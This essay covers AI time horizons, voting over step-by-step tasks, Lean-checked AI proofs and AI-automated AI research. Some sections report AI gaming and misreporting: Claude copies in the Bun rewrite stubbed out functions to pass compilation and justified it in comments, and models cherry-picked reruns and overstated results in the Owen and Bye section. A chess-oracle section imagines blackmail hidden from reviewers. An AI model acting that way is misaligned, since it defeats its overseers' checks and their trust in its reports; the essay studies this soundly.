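Horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's March 2025 study, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that long.

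METR has since added longer tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

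The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that reasonable changes to the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent, whereas a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve a model's horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimates that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

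METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and AI does worse on tasks that lack these. When METR asked models to design tests that its own staff could use, none of the designs was good enough, although the best came close. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data from work inside AI companies. Naam put the real horizon at 80 percent success at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the forecasts implied. A series of ordinary office tasks is therefore likely to need far more checks than the headline figure suggests.

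But a time horizon doesn't limit every large project. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they could be divided among many people. Its long tasks are more like repairing a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand. An AI with a one-hour horizon might therefore complete a project that would take a person years, if the project can be split into short pieces and somebody deals with the errors.

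### A million moves without a mistake

The clearest demonstration uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that starts with a stack of discs on one of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With D discs this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023 moves and 20 need 1,048,575. When earlier researchers asked language models to write out all the moves in one go, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six discs and failed almost every time with more.

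In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 discs by asking the model for one move at a time. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and instructions for choosing the next. The model returned a move and the new position, which went into the next request. The model kept no memory between requests.

A model that gets 99 percent of moves right would go wrong after about 100 moves. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked the model for each move several times and counted the answers as votes. They accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other answer. With k = 3, the move is settled if the first three answers match. Otherwise, the voting continues until one answer leads by three.

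Suppose each vote is independently right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

This is because each run of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead can be paired with one that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, by switching every vote. If the wrong answer received w votes in the first run, the right answer received w + k, and the run has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. The switched run has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). For every pair, the ratio of these probabilities is p^k to (1 − p)^k, so this ratio also gives the odds that the right answer wins.

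For s moves, the chance of making no mistake at all is the formula raised to the power s. With p = 0.99 and a million moves, it gives these results:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all million moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the lead from k = 3 to k = 4 adds about one vote per move and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. Longer chains need only slightly larger leads. At k = 5, even a chain of a billion moves would succeed about 90 percent of the time.

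The odds in the actual experiment were better than in the table, because the model made a mistake only about once in 1,000 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with k = 3. They discarded any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, since an overlong answer often means the model's reasoning has gone wrong. All 1,048,575 moves were correct.

The votes have to come often. If the model wrote out 1,000 moves at a time, with a probability of p = 0.99 of getting each move right, hardly any two attempts would agree from start to finish. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, reaching the same lead in votes would cost about 23,000 times as much. This is a reason for frequent step checks even when safety is not a concern.

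### Who solved the puzzle?

Every request gave the model a complete method for solving the Towers of Hanoi, so it didn't have to work one out: if the last move was not of the smallest disc, move the smallest disc one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it alone. Following this rule requires no foresight, and a short computer program can do it without errors. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged this. They supplied the method to test whether a model could carry out clear instructions a million times, and noted that models often suggest the same method when nobody provides one.

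The people who wrote the request had therefore done the planning and decided what counted as a step before the first move. The women with mechanical calculators at Los Alamos also followed a sequence that somebody else had worked out. The experiment shows that cheap and forgetful workers can carry out a very long plan, but not that they can come up with one.

The division of labour matters because the votes check only whether each move follows the method. The method that Meyerson and colleagues supplied works for an even number of discs. With 19 discs, the same instructions would produce 524,287 legal moves, all following the method, but leave the stack on the middle peg instead of the third. Voting on single moves would not reveal the mistake, so somebody would have to check the plan or the finished stack.

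Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models do some of the work of splitting up tasks. In a smaller experiment, models proposed ways to break multiplication problems into simpler ones, voted on the proposals, solved the pieces and voted again on how to combine the answers. With enough votes, this gave the right product every time for five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of the time for six-digit ones. The models didn't have to discover much, because breaking up a multiplication is a standard method taught in school. There is no such method for planning a factory or a campaign against a rival.

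Meyerson and colleagues also expect extreme division to make AI safer, because each request reveals very little of the world, small models can do most of the work, and separate copies that vote on the same step have few chances to collude. These features limit what a badly behaved executor could do, but they don't limit the planner. A model told to move disc 2 to the middle peg has less information about the purpose of its work than the operators at Oak Ridge had, so it has no way to object to the plan.

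### Errors that voting leaves in place

Voting removes random mistakes but does much less about mistakes that most of the voters share. Meyerson and colleagues saw a case of this at move 10,241, which took 18 votes while nearly every other move took a handful. The request listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top, and one pile had disc 14 at the bottom and disc 2 on top. Several answers treated the first disc listed, disc 14, as the top one and so moved disc 13 onto the pile. The right answer eventually won. Across the run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would explain, though discarding long and badly formatted answers made this less common.

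If the model is more likely to be wrong than right about a step, voting makes the result worse. Suppose 40 percent of its votes on one move are right and the other 60 percent all make the same mistake. The right answer then wins 23 percent of the time at k = 3 and only 2 percent at k = 10. One such move in a million is enough to ruin the chain, and it can't be detected from the votes, because a clear majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

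METR's results suggest that such steps are common outside puzzles. GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the medium-length tasks, and asking it again would not have helped on those. Planners can reduce shared mistakes by rewording the request or by using models from different developers, which Drexler recommends for critics too. A test that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion is better still, which is why mathematicians can safely split a long proof into lemmas when a computer checks each one.

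Voting also requires answers that can match. Two models can choose the same move in a puzzle, but they will write different paragraphs for a business plan, and somebody has to decide whether the differences matter. Some work can't be divided at all. The sympathetic film review lost its meaning when Ought cut it into quotations, and long software projects often depend on a programmer remembering why an earlier attempt failed. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps, or would take too much computation to divide.

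### An oracle that plans one move at a time

The planner can write down a method for a puzzle in advance because nothing responds to the moves, but a chess plan has to account for an opponent. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagined asking an oracle for a plan to beat a grandmaster. A complete plan would need a response to everything the grandmaster could do. With about 30 legal moves in each position and 40 turns, it would have to cover around 30⁴⁰, or 10⁵⁹, cases, which is too many for anyone to write down, let alone review.

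The commenter imagined a much shorter plan, which was to move a pawn to d4, look at the board and ask for another plan. Repeating this produces a whole game from about 40 questions, each answered as a bounded task. Yet the oracle and the person moving the pieces together make up a chess player, which can beat a grandmaster if the answers are good enough.

Repetition gives the oracle feedback, since each question includes the grandmaster's latest move. It also gives the oracle something like memory, because the board preserves the effects of its earlier answers. The oracle can therefore work without any record of earlier questions, as the model in the Hanoi experiment did. A company's accounts, a half-built factory or a page of notes can also preserve the effects of earlier tasks. Wiping an AI's memory between tasks therefore doesn't prevent the tasks from building on one another.

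Repetition also lets the oracle influence people over time. The commenter imagined an oracle that looked for the plan most likely to win, by any means. It might tell the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went, and then to come back for another plan. The grandmaster would realize the player had found out about an affair, and would lose the game on purpose to keep it secret. A reviewer who saw only the question about Madrid would take it for small talk.

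Ngo agreed that an AI with more drive to reach its goal would do better at such tasks. But he thought an AI could do them very well without that extra drive, so training an AI to play good chess need not produce one that blackmails people. Another commenter pointed out that chess programs behave as people want because their designers can list every option open to them. A player who accepts only legal moves will never ask about Madrid. Accepting only legal moves also limits how much the oracle can convey. A choice among 30 moves carries about five bits of information, the same as five yes-or-no answers, and a whole game carries about 200, while a page of free text can carry thousands. Outside games, though, people usually can't list every acceptable move.

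By asking for one move at a time, the player avoids committing to a plan nobody can review. After each move she can compare the position with what she expected, consult a different oracle, or stop. She may still find single moves hard to judge. A strong player sometimes gives up a bishop to win the game ten moves later, and a check on each move that counted pieces would reject that move and approve a safer-looking one that loses.

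Her freedom to stop also becomes less useful as the game goes on. Suppose she has followed 20 excellent moves without understanding them. She can refuse the next one, but she would then have to play a position too difficult for her against a grandmaster, and would probably lose. To keep a real choice, she would have to reject some good moves early on because she didn't understand them.

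## Machine-checked mathematics: steps whose checks add up

Voting on each step doesn't catch mistakes that most of the voters share. Mathematicians can avoid this by writing proofs for a computer to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a check takes so many steps that people leave it to software such as Lean, which rejects a proof if even one inference among millions is invalid.

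### Two lemmas and a theorem

A lemma is a smaller result that somebody proves on the way to a theorem. Suppose a planner wants to prove that if m is an odd whole number, then m² − 1 is a multiple of 8. For example, 7² − 1 is 48, which is 6 × 8. She gives one lemma to each of two people:

- Lemma 1: for any whole number k, the product k(k + 1) is even.
- Lemma 2: if m = 2k + 1, then m² − 1 = 4k(k + 1).

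The first person points out that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even. The second multiplies out (2k + 1)² − 1 and gets 4k² + 4k, which equals 4k(k + 1). Neither needs to know the other's lemma or what the planner wants to prove.

The planner then combines the results. Any odd number m can be written as 2k + 1, so Lemma 2 gives m² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). By Lemma 1, k(k + 1) is twice some whole number j. So m² − 1 = 8j, a multiple of 8.

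Lean checks both lemmas and, as in any formal proof, it also checks the planner's last step, which is the claim that the lemmas together imply P. In the lending example, nobody had to show that the ten lenders' approvals added up to an affordable debt. If the planner had chosen a true but useless first lemma, such as "k(k + 1) is at least k", Lean would have accepted the lemma but rejected the theorem.

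The planner can check whether the theorem follows from the two lemmas before anyone has proved them. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025), a beginner's tour of Lean, explains the word "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of a proof of any statement. She can state both lemmas, write "sorry" under each, and have Lean check the rest of the argument. Lean warns her about every "sorry" that remains, so she won't mistake the outline for a finished proof. The directors of the heat pump company, by contrast, could only estimate whether their steps would add up to a working factory.

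Errors also do much less damage than in an unchecked chain. According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 175,187 modules. With a checker, an AI could fail nine times out of ten on every module and still finish, because it would only have to try again after each failure.

### What people still have to judge

A computer can't check whether the formal statement matches what its authors meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gave an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard wrote a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it lets a, b and c be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, though it would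 reject any attempt to prove it.

A true statement weaker than the intended one is more likely to fool people, because it has a proof. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code, and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary.

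The definitions behind a statement can also be long. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the exceptional cases. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's code had proved the theorem from them.

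The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of it in Mathlib, the library of mathematics most Lean users rely on. Anyone who later proved the hypothesis therefore couldn't word the statement to suit the proof.

A dishonest worker might still change a definition or add an axiom somewhere in millions of lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out. They put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that it matched the theorem in the proof. They also exported the proof as plain data and ran it through several checkers, written in different programming languages, in case Lean itself had a flaw like the one repaired earlier that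 year. One checker took 27 minutes 42 seconds and another 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026). The volunteers certified the proof a day after its release.

### A pivotal act made only of proofs

Early in their 2021 exchange, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little. He said that if a pivotal act could consist only of proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, this would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue".

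Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. An AI might find the proof by memorizing a great many patterns from other proofs and searching very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but he considered it a plausible way to save the world.

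Ngo and Yudkowsky then discussed why using AI for science would be more dangerous. People have to read and judge a scientific result, which gives the AI a chance to mislead them. The AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world and may have to plan experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. An AI that sends proofs to a checker doesn't need to do either, and people don't have to judge whether its proofs are correct.

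But Yudkowsky knew of no pivotal act of this kind. Without the aliens, a proof has no effect until someone uses it, and every use of AI he could think of that would save the world seemed much more problematic than proving theorems. He also saw a "huge visible distance" between producing machine-readable proofs and solving the alignment problem.

### What AI has proved since then

The Riemann hypothesis, third on Ngo's list of nine tasks, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all the important zeros of this function on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It consisted of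 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper.

In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge wrote that he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation where they might work again. Claude then came up with many of the decisive steps and, he wrote, "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes judged that the proof, unlike other recent results, seemed to have needed its human guide's expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's results from October came from a single prompt.

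Claude had done more of the planning on an earlier result about the zeta function, in August, choosing the tasks and giving them to other agents. According to Anthropic, the employee who set the goal mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself vet the work. The copies searched for counterexamples and proved the finding again from scratch.

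A proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, whether the work was planned by Alpöge or by someone malicious. The 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof are parts of the finished product, so counting them does not show how many separate tasks Alpöge and Claude worked through, or which of them thought of each task.

On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in modern AI. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers with the method taught in school takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Over several decades researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes the model's proof that the best possible exponent is 9/4, which means that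 doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8.

This result has two parts. In October OpenAI published a method that achieves an exponent of 9/4, which outside researchers have since proved independently. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method has a lower exponent. Together these show that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which also has a formal proof in Lean. It is less clear who planned the work, because OpenAI has put only the company's name on its mathematical results since the summer. A spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one of these papers came from "everyone at OpenAI".

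In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously deformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed counterexamples. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* that the papers run to about 465 pages, but the Lean proof covers only the central claim that a counterexample exists. The papers also make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

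The model found two routes to the result, and only one has a Lean proof. The other uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) announced a public plan for formalizing this second route, divided into separate items, and invited readers to use their own AI systems on any of them. Morrison doesn't have to know or trust these systems, because Lean will reject a bad proof from any of them. Few other projects could safely give their steps to strangers in this way. Other mathematicians can also correct the plan.

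### Proof without understanding

Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof as a whole. An expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a version in ordinary prose would run to about 60,000 pages.

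Machine checking partly addresses the worry that people can't safely use an AI's work once it is too complicated for them to understand. They can know that a theorem is true without following its proof. But the checker verifies only the theorem, and people may need to understand more than that to predict what others will do with it.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that AI companies were putting technical validity ahead of accountability and understanding. It also said that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. The volunteers' certification the next day addressed that point about as well as anyone could, but it did not address the association's complaint that scientific power leads to other kinds of power and that AI companies now hold too much of it.

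Yudkowsky was also more concerned about the method than the theorem. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the method should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including some of the work of improving AI. He compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. That uranium wouldn't be ready for a bomb, but the same equipment might soon make bomb-grade uranium.

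Williams (2026) raises another possibility in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Williams also recalls Bostrom's scenario in which an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. Claude helped prove the hypothesis without doing this. That fits Ngo's guess that proving it doesn't require an AI to seek power, but it is weak evidence about tasks further down his list.

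### Correct results that change what people can do

Some mathematical results matter to people who have never heard of them, because mathematics protects their messages and bank accounts. Cryptographers are replacing many current encryption and digital signature methods with ones meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for such signatures, and it had survived two years of expert review.

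Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reported an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. If a key should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, halving its strength reduces that to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the paper was published, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

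This was a bounded task, with a narrow question, a modest budget, an end point and an answer that other experts could check. It also settled a small contest, since nobody is likely to choose HAWK as a standard now. The result did no direct harm because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. If banks had been using it, the same result from the same 60 hours of work could have caused an emergency.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind the main US standards for resisting quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Lean checked the proofs, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The check was the same for the attack as for the three security results.

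Judging what the attack meant for real systems required people who knew which systems were in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organizations to continue moving to the new methods. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

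Neither result is the pivotal act that Yudkowsky was looking for, since breaking a signature scheme doesn't stop anyone from building dangerous AI. But a planner could use theorem proving for other strategic ends, and the executors might not notice, just as the person who proved that k(k + 1) is even didn't know why the planner wanted it. A lemma about lattices can look the same whether it belongs to an attack or to a proof of security.

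Checking that a proof is correct therefore does not check the consequences of proving it. To check those in the same way, somebody would have to state "nobody comes to harm" as precisely as Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis, and include every relevant fact about the world. For HAWK, one of those facts was that no bank had started using it, and work on the proof would not have revealed that.

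## AI research done task by task inside AI companies

Yudkowsky expected the method behind the Riemann proof to also help AI improve AI. AI companies already use their models for this, by giving them huge numbers of limited tasks. The resulting speedup in AI development is the closest current example of a strategically important outcome built from such tasks. Drexler described something similar in 2019, with AI services gradually taking over the parts of AI research.

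### The parts of a research project

Suppose a team wants a chatbot to stop guessing when it doesn't know an answer. The project has six parts:

1. Choosing a question: does the chatbot guess because its trainers rewarded confident answers?
2. Designing an experiment: train two copies, take points off one of them for wrong guesses, and compare the two.
3. Writing the code that trains and tests both copies.
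4. Running the code, which may take days on hundreds of chips and means restarting whatever crashes.
5. Analysing the results: the second copy guesses less, but does it also refuse questions it could have answered?
6. Deciding what comes next: fix the refusals, run a bigger experiment or drop the idea.

Epoch AI, a research group, divides the work more finely, into over 60 tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how much of it AI can do.

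The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and so far they have been right. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people from many occupations used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

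AI that does only the engineering might still change the pace of the field. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of AI research consists of writing and improving software. If so, a company could speed up its research considerably even if its AI had no original ideas.

### How much faster does the research go?

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Code per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 level. Neither figure measures research progress, since more code is not always better.

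In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic looked at who leads the work as well as who writes the code. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings and may be too generous to work that resembles their own. If they applied the same standard in both months, though, the increase is more informative than the 26 percent figure itself. Asking people has problems too. METR (2026) had found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

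The best outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR relied partly on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,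 saying it could help other developers.

A 45-fold increase in code and a twofold increase in progress are compatible. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose coding used to take half of the team's time and now goes 45 times as fast. The whole project then runs 1.96 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the team would still spend as long choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. Any further gain would have to come from speeding up those other tasks.

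METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

A software project from May 2026 shows how a series of limited AI tasks works. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, consisted of 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. Zig leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves, and their mistakes kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun and works at Anthropic, describes moving the whole program to Rust in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5. He estimates that three engineers who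 knew the program well would have needed about a year, and that the AI cost around $165,000.

Sumner made the main decisions before any translation began. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before having Claude translate all 1,448.

He used about 50 automated loops over the 11 days. In each, one copy of Claude did a job, such as translating a file. Two other copies saw only the resulting changes and looked for reasons they were wrong, and another copy made the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. None of the code worked when they first finished translating. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a form a computer can run, listed about 16,000 errors. The copies worked through these next, and then through the tests that the program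 still failed.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the loop and left the code to Claude. Some copies of Claude that were told to get the code to compile replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which passed the check but brought Bun no closer to working. They also wrote long comments to justify this. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

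He also had a good way to check the whole program. Bun's tests make more than a million comparisons, and they are written in a third language, so they could run on both versions. He adopted the translation only after it passed all of them on six kinds of computer. Even so, users later ran into some of the 19 faults that the translation had introduced. One fault, which the tests missed, was a temporary value of 64 where the original code had 2,048. It cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

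Claude Code, the tool that coordinated the 64 copies of Claude, runs on Bun. Since June it has used the translated version, which those copies wrote, and it starts 10 percent faster on Linux. The gain is modest, but AI produced it by improving a tool that people use to develop AI.

### Research with no original to copy

The old version of Bun showed what the new one should do. AI has done much worse on research projects, which have nothing like that to aim for.

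In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents two questions that human researchers had already answered in papers not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on rented chips for each question. The human researchers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

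The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted how the engineering would go had expected the agents to get stuck. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the human researchers' early ones. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not work.

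Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Checking each step does little good if whoever plans the next step doesn't act on the results.

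Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it attempted one of the questions with different software. *InnovatorBench*, a test of earlier models, had also found them impatient and bad at managing resources.

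Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, measured invention more directly. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method, giving each 3,000 hours of chip time. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what the company's own staff can get from it.

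Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the one with the best score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that assigned thousands of such projects would therefore have to check every result, which would take up some of the time it hoped to save.

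A shortage of ideas is only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that apparently already knew the human method, reproduced some of it and scored higher than the other models, but still fell short of the original.

AI's judgement may be improving, though. In an internal Anthropic experiment, Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. The article also describes the experiment as a test of whether Claude could choose a better step than the human, so it is unclear exactly what the score measures. Epoch's staff have also tested models on their own regular work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye,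 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65 percent on average. When one of their colleagues had earlier tried to hand his job over to AI, it failed every task.

### How soon might AI do the rest?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one company's research, but METR found that this kind of figure could be anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9.

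Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November, he gave about a 20 percent chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He had argued in earlier writing that extra researchers, human or artificial, can't easily make up for a shortage of computing power to run experiments. If he is right, experiments would count in the formula above as part of the work that AI doesn't affect.

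The two sides can agree on every figure from 2026 and still disagree about what happens next. If judgement is one more skill that models pick up with training, the limit on the overall pace of research will soon rise. If judgement or experiments remain hard to speed up, companies may write ever more code while their research moves at little more than double its old pace.

### When AI chooses the next task

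If AI learns to choose the next experiment well, each job could stay as limited as before, with a budget, a deadline and a check, but the series of jobs might no longer have an end.

Sumner's loops ended because the list of jobs ran out. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and when it reached zero the translation was ready. Research tends to create new jobs, since every result suggests further experiments. If a list starts with N jobs and each finished job adds r new ones on average, the expected total is

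N / (1 − r)

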